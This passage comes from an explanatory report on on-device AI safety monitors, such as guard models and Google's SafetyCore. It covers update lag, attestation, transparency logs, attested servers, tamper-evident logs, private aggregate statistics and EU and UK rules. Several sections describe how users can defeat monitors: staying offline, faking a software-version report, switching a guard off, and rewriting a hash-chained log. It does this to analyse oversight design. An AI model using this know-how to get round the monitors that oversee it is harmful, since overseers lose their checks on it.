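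Some corrections don't need new weights, because guards such as Shieldstral take their question or policy as text. A developer could send phones a new question about a recent type of scam much faster than gigabytes of weights. But changing the wording won't reliably fix a weakness in how the model processes messages.

To get a correction, each phone has to connect, download the new version and install it. A phone that stays offline keeps the faulty monitor, so working offline, one of the attractions of local checking, also delays corrections.

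A simple model shows how long an old version can persist. Suppose that a share s of phones never update, and that a share u of the other outdated phones update each day. After t days, the share of phones with the old monitor is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − u)^t

If s is 5% and u is 20% (both invented values), about 25% of phones still have the old monitor after a week, and about 5% after a month. Faster delivery would help in the first few weeks, but not with the 5% that never update.

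Jungco (2026) reports in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* that more than 40% of Android devices, those running Android 12 or older, no longer receive critical security updates. These phones may still have a current monitor, because SafetyCore supports Android 9 and later and updates separately from the operating system. Heise online's *New numbers on version distribution* reports that about 95% of devices ran Android 9 or later. However, malware could exploit known security flaws in an old operating system to interfere with even a current monitor.

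Even a quick update may not fix enough. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 Google report on newly discovered flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Half were variations of flaws that developers had already patched. A guard's maker could have the same problem if it trained the guard on reported errors but left similar ones uncorrected. Each update also gives the new version to people who studied the old one, and they can start testing again.

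Someone who has found a way past a monitor that restrains them may try to keep the old version by blocking updates or leaving the device offline. An employer can require updates on a managed laptop, but nobody can require them on a private computer that its owner controls.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A maker can't recall published weights, so it can offer a corrected version but can't force anyone to use it. There can be a great many copies. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

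An old monitor mainly puts the people who still rely on it at risk, whereas an old chatbot can still help someone who wants to misuse it. Attackers can also study the old monitor for weaknesses that the new version may share. If Mistral corrected Shieldstral, someone would have to convert the new version for phones, and every developer who had built the old one into an app would have to update that app. A model in 80 apps could require 80 separate updates, and some of the developers may have stopped maintaining their apps.

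A shared service such as SafetyCore avoids this problem, because one update corrects the monitor for every app that uses it. But until that update arrives, all of those apps have the same errors. They also share one company's view of what is harmful. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist whom Nolan quotes, raises a similar concern about OpenAI's guards, warning that any safety standard reflects the priorities of the organisation that wrote it and the limits of its models.

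If an app depends on its maker's server, the maker can also have the server refuse any phone with an outdated monitor until the user updates it. This works only if the phone's report of its software is reliable. A user who controls the phone may be able to make it report the new version while it runs the old one.

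## Proof that a device is running the monitor

A company that wants to turn away phones with outdated monitors needs a report that the phone's user cannot forge. Attestation is meant to provide one. It is a statement of exactly which software a device is running, signed by a chip in the device with a key that the owner cannot read or change.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which they wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a "relying party", such as a bank, decides what to do with the result. One organisation can be both the verifier and the relying party.

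### How a device proves what it is running

Suppose an employer lets laptops onto the company network only if they are running the guard that blocks client records. The check has five steps:

1. When the laptop starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first. Before starting the next program, it calculates that program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash where the next program cannot change it.
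2. Each program then measures the one after it in the same way, from the start-up software to the core of the operating system and finally the monitor. An altered program can't hide the alteration, because an earlier program measured it before it ran.
3. The employer's server sends the laptop a random number. A protected part of the laptop signs the number and the hashes together. The laptop can't reuse an old answer, because that answer would contain a different number.
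4. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server lets the laptop onto the network.

The measurements have to include the guard's weights, threshold and written policy as well as its program, because all of these affect its verdicts.

A server can also release a key or a model at the last step. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an AI model in encrypted form and sends the key only after the device passes the check. The device decrypts the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Offline Model Guard, a research system for phones described by Huang and colleagues, works this way. This would protect a monitor's secrecy as well as its integrity, because the user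 could not read the model on their phone.

Attestation can also help with revision. Birkholz and colleagues describe a server that checks which programs are in a device's isolated environment, then updates or removes any that break its current policy.

### What the proof leaves out

A successful check proves that particular software was running on a particular chip at about a particular time. The time is approximate because the random number shows when the laptop signed the hashes, but not when it measured the software. A laptop that started on Monday could sign Monday's measurements on Friday. The software could also change just after the check, and more frequent checks shorten this gap but can't eliminate it.

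The proof doesn't establish that all content passed through the monitor, because an unaltered monitor can be running while an app never sends it anything. The employer could reduce this problem by also requiring approved versions of the operating system and the chat app, so that it knows the app sends every message to the monitor. The employer would still learn nothing about an employee's personal phone.

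Attestation also doesn't measure accuracy, so a guard that often flags harmless texts would still pass the check. Chung and Badhe add that attestation identifies a software release but doesn't establish that the release uses people's data appropriately. If the approved version of a monitor sends every verdict to the employer, attestation confirms only that the employee's laptop has that version.

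### The remote party needs something to withhold

A laptop with an altered monitor still works, but it can't produce a statement that the server will accept. This matters only if the server controls something the user needs. The table shows how this condition applies in several situations.

| Situation | Who wants the proof | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptop | The employer | The company network and client records |
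| Child's account in a chat app | The company behind the app | The account |
| Closed model that runs on the device | The model's maker | The key that decrypts the model |
| Adult who turned on scam warnings | The user | Nothing, but the user already wants the monitor to run |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | The model's maker or the state | Nothing |

Someone who runs downloaded weights offline never has to contact a server, so the model's maker can't use one to require proof that a monitor is running. Better hardware wouldn't change this, because the maker gave up its means of enforcement when it published the weights.

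A maker that keeps its weights closed has more power over the user, but it can lose that power after the first check if it issues a key that works indefinitely. A key that expires after a week would require repeated checks, but the model would stop working for anyone who stayed offline longer. Losing access to a closed model also may not deter users much, because they can switch to an open-weight model, and the best of these are only slightly behind.

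### How far isolated hardware can be trusted

All of this assumes that the user can't extract the key from the chip or interfere with the part that signs. Birkholz and colleagues note that this protection ranges from the operating system's ordinary separation between programs to specialised hardware designed to withstand physical attacks. An attacker who obtained keys during manufacturing could forge statements without touching the device.

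Companies that depend on isolated hardware assume it can be broken. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might defeat some of the hardware protections and extract the data being processed. To make this harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks made before a server enters service.

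In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would also run in Google's data centres. Apple says it doesn't rely solely on isolated hardware there, partly because attackers can infer secrets from indirect traces such as how long a calculation takes (a side-channel attack). For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so a flaw in one company's hardware should not be enough to forge it.

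These precautions suit machines in a guarded building better than a phone, which stays with a user who may be the attacker.

Outside assessments have also found weaknesses in attested servers. Census Labs, a security company, tested attestation on cloud machines with Nvidia graphics processors. The basic guarantees worked as intended, but outsiders couldn't see the source code of some low-level software that the machines measured. A matching hash shows that this software is the expected version, but not that it is safe.

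On phones, isolation also has practical drawbacks. Huang and colleagues explain that the protected memory is small, so designers have to fit the whole model into it or protect only the most sensitive parts. In one system, isolation lengthened a language model's wait by 5–28%. The same increase would raise the small Llama Guard's wait from 2.5 seconds to between 2.6 and 3.2 seconds.

That delay is tolerable, but the lack of ready-made software is probably a bigger obstacle. To protect a model this way, a developer has to make the model's format, the AI software and the phone's processors all work with the isolated environment. A large company such as Apple can do this for its own phones, but most app developers can't.

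### Who writes the approved list

Some owners object that attestation lets companies decide what software people may run on their own devices. Attestation's design does treat the owner as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to modify the part that produces the evidence or extract its keys.

GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android that people can install in place of their phone's original system, doesn't include SafetyCore, though its users can choose to install it. A messaging service that accepted only operating systems approved by Google would turn away a GrapheneOS phone even if its owner had installed an unaltered copy of the monitor. People would still be free to run GrapheneOS, but few would want to if enough banks and messaging services had the same rule.

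Defenders of attestation reply that it identifies the software on a device, while the relying party decides which software to accept. Birkholz and colleagues leave that policy to each relying party, so a bank could add GrapheneOS to its list of accepted systems. Owners can also keep running whatever they like, since a refusal only denies them access to someone else's service. A hospital has good reason to check a device before sending it patients' records.

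This answers the objection in principle but less well in practice. A bank would have to approve every new release of every small operating system to serve very few customers, and accepting one large company's list would be much easier. The reply is therefore most convincing for an employer checking laptops it owns, and least convincing for a service that people can hardly do without.

Attestation can also reduce people's privacy, because the evidence describes their device and software in detail. An attacker who learned that a phone was running an old software version with known flaws would know how to target it. Birkholz and colleagues mention a partial remedy, Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a large approved group without revealing which member it is.

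### The SafetyCore dispute

Users may also want proof, because they may doubt that the monitor on their phone does only what its maker says. Many Android users doubted this about SafetyCore in early 2025.

Google announced the image warnings in October 2024, and 9to5Google's *What's new in the November 2024 Google System Updates* (2024) lists SafetyCore among the changes for 7 November. The service reached phones gradually, so many people noticed it only months later. 9to5Google's *What is the 'SafetyCore' app on my Android phone?* reports that the Play Store described it only as a service that "provides safety features for Android devices".

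A consumer-rights wiki from Rossmann Group dates the rollout to 22 January 2025 and objects that Google installed the app without telling people or asking for their consent. The release notes weaken the claim that the rollout was secret, but they don't show that users consented, and a line in a monthly list of system changes gives little notice to an owner who finds an unfamiliar app on their phone.

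Kaspersky, a security company, found that the complaints were mainly about this lack of warning and choice, and that no independent experts had reported a privacy problem. SafetyCore's average rating on Google Play was 2.4 stars, and many reviewers worried that it was a virus. Owners could uninstall it, though Kaspersky warned that a later update might reinstall it.

Google responded that SafetyCore does not perform client-side scanning, according to The Hacker News' *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification* (2025). That is correct if SafetyCore worked as Google described, but most users had no practical way to check that it did.

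### What a public log lets users check

To address this problem, Google keeps a public record of its software, called a transparency log. For every version of an app, Google records the hash of the app's file, the type of hash, the app's package name and the version number. Users can calculate the hash of the copy on their phone and look for it in the log. A match means that they have an official version rather than one made specially for them.

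The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Google signs this hash. If Google later altered or removed an entry, the log would no longer be consistent with earlier signed hashes, and anyone who had kept one could detect the change. Google says entry 39 in its log for system services is a test entry that it added by mistake and cannot delete.

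A log like this protects against a rare but serious threat. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a member of Google's Android security team, writes that a hacker, a corrupt employee or a court order could lead to a harmful update for selected users. Checking the signature wouldn't expose such an update, because the attacker might have the signing key or Google might have signed it under orders. With a log, the attacker must either list the altered version publicly or risk detection because it is missing from the log.

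In its technical documentation, Google claims only that the hash in each log entry belongs to a particular version of an official app. Users therefore can't use the log to check what SafetyCore looks for, how often it is wrong or whether it sends results anywhere. If Google changed SafetyCore for everyone, the log would list the new version like any other. Users might expect the log to prove more, since Google tells them, under the heading "You're in control of your data", that the logs verify its claims about the package.

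To find out what a version of SafetyCore does, researchers have to study the program itself, which is harder because Google hasn't published its source code or models. According to davek, the messaging app Signal does publish its source code, and outsiders can use it to check that the finished Android app matches.

Few people will check their own phones. Google's instructions for doing this involve extracting the app and using command-line tools on a computer. Researchers can do some of this work for everyone, because what they learn about a logged version applies to every phone that has it. But they can't tell whether a stranger's phone has that version, so an altered copy might go unnoticed if the person it targets never checks.

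In 2026 Google extended logging to more of its software. *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, from Google, promises a log entry for every production Android app Google releases after 1 May 2026. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that apps last updated before that date won't appear, so a missing entry is not always a sign of tampering. By November 2026, Google had stopped adding entries to the log for system services but kept it available for checking older versions.

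It isn't clear how much outside supervision the new log has. davek describes it as "independently witnessed", but Google's technical documentation says the company still plans to connect it to a public network of witnesses. Witnesses are outsiders who keep copies of the signed hashes and compare them. Without them, Google could in principle show one version of the log to researchers and another to a targeted user.

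### Checking on a server that its operator cannot read

Attestation can also work in the other direction, with a server proving to a phone which software it runs. The phone can refuse to send the user's message if the server doesn't provide this proof. Apple and Google both use this arrangement for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A guard model could run on the same kind of server, where it could be larger and more accurate than one that fits on a phone, and the message would stay private from the operator.

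Apple's phones encrypt each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can read it. The server deletes the user's data once it has returned the answer, and Apple's staff cannot read the data before then, even during an emergency. Within 90 days of logging a release, Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect.

Apple limits what an attacker can read after taking over one server. The phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and Apple chooses the group without knowing who sent the request, so the attacker can't direct a particular person's requests to the compromised server. If there were 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 50 of them (both invented numbers), that server could read at most about 0.5% of requests.

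Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system. The servers discard a user's data when the session ends, and administrators cannot access the data. An outside company relays the requests so that Google's servers don't receive the user's IP address. Pixel owners can see in the settings when their phone has used the service.

The two systems differed in how much outsiders could verify. Google published hashes of its server software at launch, but it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to. Until then, users had to trust Google's own checks that the servers were running the logged software. Apple had made public inspection a requirement of its system from the start, although when it extended the system to Google's data centres, it began with a preview period without all the protections.

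Outside reviews are useful because engineers can introduce faults when they build a good design. NCC Group (2025) examined Google's system and reported several findings. It considered the review's coverage reasonable but noted limits for a few components. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reviewed a comparable service from Meta over 12 weeks and identified 28 issues, 8 of high severity. One of the 8 was that the attestation didn't guarantee freshness, which the random number provides in the laptop example.

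Apple commissioned an outside audit of the controls over the system that prepares servers for use. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, point out that the audit doesn't cover how the AI service itself behaves.

The phone is a further weakness, because it has to check the server's attestation before sending anything. If someone altered the phone's software, it could skip the check or send the message elsewhere. Attestation would still protect messages from a thief or a dishonest administrator in the data centre, so davek goes too far in calling attested servers "security theater" unless users can also verify the software on their devices. But users who can't verify that software have to trust the company that writes it, which in Apple's case also runs the service.

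Running the monitor on such a server fully restores two of the five guarantees, integrity and revision. Users can't alter the guard because they have no access to the machine, and the operator's staff can't alter it without changing the measurements. This is stronger integrity than an ordinary server provides, since staff there can change the guard unnoticed. The operator can also correct the guard once for everyone, as long as phones accept the new version.

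Coverage depends on where the main model runs. If it runs on the same servers as the guard, every request has to pass through the guard to get an answer. If the guard only checks pictures that friends send each other, it depends on the phone to submit them, and a user who controls the phone may be able to prevent that.

The server can keep the guard's weights secret from users, but this limits how well outsiders can verify what the guard does. A hash in a public log does not reveal the guard's rules. If an operator published the guard's program but kept its weights private, outsiders could confirm that everyone's messages went through the same guard, but could not work out everything it blocks.

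Apple's servers cannot provide a record of past conversations, because they have no general-purpose logging and keep no user data after sending the answer to the phone. If a parent complained that a chatbot on such a server had given a child dangerous advice, Apple could show which software was running that day, but not what the child asked or whether a guard had checked the reply.

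## Logs on the device, central audit trails and aggregate statistics

Like Apple's servers, a monitor on a phone leaves no record to examine later unless the phone keeps one or sends one somewhere. Central logs carry privacy risks, which give developers a reason to look for a less intrusive substitute. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what someone needs the record for.

### What an audit trail is for

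An audit trail is a lasting record of events from which someone other than the person recorded can reconstruct what happened. People use one in at least five ways:

- Reconstructing an incident. A parent may ask how a chatbot's dangerous reply reached a child.
- Seeing a pattern across accounts. A fraudster may spread a campaign over fifty accounts, none of which looks suspicious alone.
- Acting against an abuser. A company that controls access to its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, as Casper and colleagues note.
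- Measuring errors. The monitor's maker wants to know how often it flags harmless messages, and whether the latest version does so less.
- Showing compliance. A hospital may have to satisfy a regulator that its monitor was running when staff used a chatbot.

These uses require different information, so a substitute that works well for one can be useless for another. An investigator reconstructing an incident needs the details of one conversation and nothing about anyone else's. The maker needs totals from many people, without names, to measure errors.

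### A log that stays on the device

The monitor could keep its log on the phone. An entry might give the time, the monitor's version, the rule it applied and its decision, but it needn't include the message. None of this leaves the phone until the person holding it shares the log.

A log kept on the user's own device works well if the user wants others to see it. For example, someone who lost money to a phone scammer could show their bank that the phone never warned them. But a user who controls the device can edit or delete the log if it shows something they would rather hide.

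In a chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, which makes editing easier to detect. The fingerprint is a hash, like those used in attestation. The example below uses invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | What it records | Fingerprint of the entry before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: checked a reply, passed it | None |
| 2 | Tuesday: checked a reply, blocked it | 7c1 |
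| 3 | Wednesday: checked a picture, passed it | e40 |

If a teenager changes "blocked" to "passed" in entry 2, the entry's fingerprint changes, say to 19a, and no longer matches the e40 in entry 3. But someone who can change entry 2 can also write 19a into entry 3 and recalculate the fingerprints in any later entries, so the whole chain would look intact.

Other people can detect the change only if they already hold a fingerprint made after Tuesday's entry was added to the log. For example, if the teenager's phone sent the fingerprint of entry 3 to a parent's phone on Wednesday night, the altered log will not match it. A fingerprint sent on Monday would not reveal the change, because it doesn't cover Tuesday's entry.

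A parent can tell from the fingerprints sent to their phone that the log exists and when it grew, but can't read the entries. However, an entry such as "Tuesday, self-harm, blocked" has so few possible wordings that an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. Every entry therefore needs to include a long random number, which prevents this.

No chain can reveal an event that the monitor never logged. If the teenager switched the monitor off on Tuesday and on again on Wednesday, entry 3 would follow entry 1 with a valid fingerprint. The monitor could write an entry every hour while it was running, so that switching it off would leave a gap. But a flat battery could also leave a gap, and a parent would have to decide which explanation to believe.

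A log on one phone also contains nothing about other phones, so it can't reveal a fraud spread over fifty accounts. The monitor's maker can't use it to ban anyone or count errors unless people send their logs in. On-device logs suit company laptops much better, because the employer can collect fingerprints of each laptop's log every few minutes and ask for the full log only after an incident.

### Adding up reports that nobody can read

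A maker can measure errors by collecting only totals, without individual logs. In May 2026 Google announced a system for this, which it plans to use with SafetyCore. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that when a model runs only on people's devices, its developer can't tell whether it is getting worse as slang changes, is less accurate in the lighting common in one region, or has a different error rate in real use than in tests.

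The system relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of many devices' reports but no individual report. Google had already used two generations of this method, but both required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. In the new system, each phone sends only one message. The description closely matches a protocol that Gascón, Raykova and others at Google had published earlier. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) explains how that protocol works.

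Suppose Google wants to know how many of three phones showed a warning this week. The true answers are 1, 0 and 1. In a much simplified version, the steps are:

1. Each phone picks a secret random number as its key and adds it to its answer. With keys of 58, 23 and 71, the phones get 59, 23 and 72.
2. Each phone also encrypts its key so that only a committee of other devices can unlock it. It sends the disguised answer and the encrypted key to Google in one message.
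3. Google's server adds up the disguised answers and gets 154. It also adds up the encrypted keys without opening them, which this type of encryption allows.
4. The committee unlocks only the sum of the keys, 152.
5. The server subtracts 152 from 154 and learns that two phones showed a warning.

The server never gets any individual key, so it can't determine whether the 59 encrypts a 1 or a 0. The real protocol uses far stronger encryption than adding a number, and each phone can report a long list of answers at once. A phone had to upload less than 500 kilobytes to report a list of 100,000 numbers.

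No committee member can unlock the keys alone. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who assumed a committee of 100 in their tests, show that individual reports stay secret as long as most members are honest and don't work with the server. A dishonest server might still submit one person's key for unlocking and claim it was the total. To prevent this, a second group of devices checks that the total includes keys from many different phones and counts each key only once.

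That checking takes more work as the number of phones grows. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) reduce the work enough that a committee member can check a total from 8 million phones in under a second. They also close a gap in the original security proof. Eight million is less than 1% of SafetyCore's roughly one billion installations, but a sample that size is more than enough to measure how often a common error occurs.

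Google also runs the calculation inside isolated hardware with attestation. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding ways to extract data from such hardware. If someone breaks into it, the encryption still hides each person's report. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes an earlier Google system for finding new words that people type. In that system, the hardware had to decrypt the individual reports to add them up.

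### How noise hides one person

An exact total can still reveal one phone's answer. If Google published a count of 2,000 warnings with a certain phone and 1,999 without it, anyone could work out that this phone had shown a warning. The server could also create many fake phones, add a single real one and subtract the fake answers from the total to get the real one. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their encryption alone doesn't prevent this, and they suggest adding differential privacy.

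Differential privacy means adding a controlled amount of random noise to a statistic so that it reveals very little about any one person. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's phone can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

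For counts, developers often draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which usually gives values near zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is

√2 × c / ε

where c is the most that one phone can add to the count. If every phone reports only whether it showed a warning, c is 1. At ε = 1, a true count of 2,000 is then off by about 1.4, and the published figure lies between 1,995 and 2,005 more than 99% of the time. The table shows what happens under other conditions.

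| True count | Most one phone can add | ε | Typical error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.07% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1 | 707 | 35% |

Aggregate statistics give the maker an excellent estimate of how often a common event happens but nothing useful about any one abuser. If one person's monitor blocked 500 threats in a week, their phone would still add only 1 to the count. Letting it add all 500 would require so much noise that the total would be nearly useless. This limit follows from the privacy guarantee, so better engineering can't produce a statistic that protects every individual and also identifies the dangerous ones.

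The noise makes counts for small groups much less reliable than counts for large ones. A new scam in a language with few speakers, for example, might produce only 20 warnings. Google's system for new words also drops any word whose noisy count falls below a threshold, because a rare word might identify someone. A monitor's maker that applied the same rule could miss the errors that affect the fewest people.

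Van Overveldt and Ramage report an ε of ln(3), or about 1.1, for each device per week, so one phone's participation could make any result at most three times as likely. An older method, which added the noise on each phone, guaranteed only ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. That allows a factor of about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The newer system was also more useful, finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

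These guarantees weaken with repetition. If a server could add fresh noise to the same reports a hundred times and average the results, most of the noise would cancel out. Google's system for finding new words therefore lets each analysis use a set of reports only once. Before uploading anything, phones also check that the programs handling their data appear in a public log. But someone who takes part every week for a year still has much weaker protection over the year than in any single week.

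Gascón and Raykova do not give the ε or the committee size for SafetyCore, and outsiders need both to judge how private its statistics will be.

### What a total can say about errors

Gascón and Raykova write that totals will let engineers measure a safety model's "true positive" rate, the share of harmful content it catches, without seeing the content. This is harder than counting warnings. A phone can record that it blurred a picture, but not whether the picture really showed nudity. It could report whether the user opened the picture, but people open blurred pictures for many reasons. Missed pictures are even harder to measure, because the phone took no action that it could count.

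*Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, in which language models on the company's servers read and judge people's data inside isolated hardware that releases only noisy totals. Google uses it for its Recorder app. A similar system could estimate a monitor's errors fairly well, but phones would have to upload people's pictures in encrypted form, and Google has promised that the content SafetyCore processes stays on the device.

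A maker that collects only aggregate statistics also has to decide in advance what the phones will count. An investigator who hears of a new kind of fraud can search a central log of last month's conversations for it, but can't find it in a total of last month's warnings unless the phones were already counting that kind of fraud.

### Phones that send no report

All these statistics describe only the phones that report. Suppose a million phones came with a monitor and 2% of their users have removed it. Of the remaining 980,000 phones, 0.5% (4,900) report that the monitor blocked a written threat. The maker wants to know how many of the million people tried to write one, but the reports leave out the 20,000 who removed the monitor.

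If none of the 20,000 people who removed the monitor wrote a threat, the answer is 4,900, or 0.49%. If all of them did, it is 24,900, or 2.49%. The reports are consistent with anything in between. In general, if a share m of phones is missing and the others show a rate p, the true rate lies between

(1 − m) × p and (1 − m) × p + m

The range is always as wide as the share of phones that are missing. In this example, the noise changes the count by one or two people, while the missing phones leave 20,000 people unaccounted for. Collecting reports from more phones that have the monitor wouldn't narrow the range.

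Both extremes are unlikely. If the people who removed the monitor were ten times as likely to write threats as everyone else, the true rate would be about 0.59%. But the maker can't learn that multiple from the reports, and people who remove a monitor probably differ from those who keep it in the behaviour the maker wants to measure. Some phones may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as being offline for a long time. For an open-weight model, nobody knows how many copies people are running, so the missing share is unknown too.

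A phone can also send a false report. Willow keeps each phone's answer secret but doesn't check whether it is true. Bell-Clark and colleagues believe that known methods for checking inputs would fit their protocol. Such a check could reject an answer of 5,000 where only 0 or 1 makes sense, but it couldn't detect that a phone had reported 0 when the truth was 1. A few false answers hardly change a large total, so they are less of a problem for measuring errors than for proving what one person's phone did.

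### Reports that users choose to send

Users can also report problems to the maker. If a monitor blocks a nurse's harmless question about overdoses, the nurse could press a button that sends the maker the question, the score and the monitor's version. Unlike aggregate statistics, this gives the maker an example to study and train on, and the nurse has agreed to share it.

Such reports also help when the user is the victim of abuse. Someone who receives threats in an encrypted chat can forward them to the company behind the app, which can then ban the sender even though it couldn't read the chat itself. If several victims report the same person, the company can see a pattern that wouldn't be visible from any one phone.

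However, abusers don't report themselves, so user reports don't help with a person who uses a model on their own computer to plan a crime. Reports also overrepresent the errors that people notice. People notice immediately when their message is wrongly blocked, but they may not discover for weeks that their phone missed a scam. The maker also can't calculate an error rate from the number of reports, because it doesn't know what fraction of errors people report. A thousand reports of false alarms could mean about 20,000 false alarms if one person in twenty reports them, or 100,000 if one in a hundred does.

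Totals and voluntary reports therefore work better together. For example, totals could show that warnings doubled after an update, and reports could show that the new version was flagging recipes.

European law now gives reports of misuse a role as well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The suggested safeguards include content filters and "notice and action mechanisms", through which people report a problem and the company responds. The regulation mentions following up cases of misuse mainly for companies that keep control of their system, for example by offering it through a website. Open-source release is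 also a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires audit trails for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which are subject to its strictest duties. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that these systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in a crowd.

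Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for at least six months unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Deployers must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. A person who uses a system privately is not a deployer and has none of these duties.

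None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists in an annex, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A phone monitor gets frequent updates, so its maker might have to decide whether a new guard model counts as a significant design change.

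Most local monitors probably won't fall under these rules. The European Commission describes two ways a system can become high-risk in its draft guidelines, matching the two dates. The list of sensitive areas includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not content filters. Blurring pictures on an adult's phone or warning about scam calls doesn't obviously fit any entry.

The regulated-product route is less clear. Phones are radio equipment, which is on the Act's list of regulated products. The guard would also have to be a "safety component", and the law would have to require an outside body to assess the phone. Under the 2026 changes, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A guard against self-harm could arguably qualify. It is doubtful that ordinary phones need outside assessment, because product law often lets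 manufacturers follow agreed standards and assess their own products.

A monitor on a managed device is more likely to count as high-risk. The high-risk list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and systems that detect forbidden behaviour by students during tests. A guard that only stops employees from pasting client records into a chatbot may fall outside it. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft as excluding routine tools with little effect on people but including those whose results materially affect a worker's rights or prospects. If the same guard sent managers a weekly count of each employee's blocked messages, the high-risk rules would be much more likely to apply. If they did, the employer would also have to tell workers and their representatives before using the guard.

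Even a high-risk monitor wouldn't necessarily create a central audit trail. Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and authorities can demand a provider's logs only to the same extent. An employer that collects logs from its laptops controls them and must keep them. If a monitor's log never leaves the user's phone, the monitor's maker would still have to build the logging function but would have no log to keep or hand over.

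## Monitors required by law: nudity blocking and scanning for illegal images

The AI Act regulates monitors that companies have chosen to build. The British government wants to make Apple and Google put a monitor that blocks nude images on every phone and tablet that a child uses. In the European Union, lawmakers have argued since 2022 about whether to require or allow companies to search people's messages for images of child sexual abuse. Both kinds of monitor restrict the person using the device.

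### The British plan

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children in Britain from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Under the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, phones and tablets would block nudity by default, and only an adult who had passed an age check could turn the blocking off. The companies had to cover both new and existing devices, and they could not collect any data. If they failed to act, the government would pass a law with fines, and it was considering criminal liability for executives as a last resort.

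Apple had already done part of this by introducing age checks for iPhone users in Britain and turning on its nudity protections for anyone it hadn't verified as an adult. But those protections didn't cover the camera, search or most other companies' apps, so a child could still take a nude picture and send it through another messaging service.

When the three months ended, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, reported to Parliament on the talks. According to *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, both companies had developed operating system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude images, and had made progress on blocking such images instead of blurring them. Nandy called this a step in the right direction but too little for the scale of the problem, and promised a law.

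The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* sets out the principles for nudity blocking. The blocking must be on by default and work across the whole device, including the camera and other companies' apps. Only adults who prove their age should be able to take, view or send a nude image. This would take the decision away from parents as well as children. A parent can currently switch off Google's image warnings on a supervised phone, but could not lift this block for a 17-year-old.

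Nandy promised the bill "as soon as we can" but gave no date, and said the government would reconsider if the companies built the protections first. According to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, ministers had not yet decided which devices the law would cover or how adults would prove their age.

### Arguments over blocking

The main argument for blocking is that many abuse images are taken with a child's own camera. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, describes how adults groom or blackmail children into photographing themselves. Nobody can reliably remove every copy of such a picture once it has spread, so it is much better to stop the phone from taking it.

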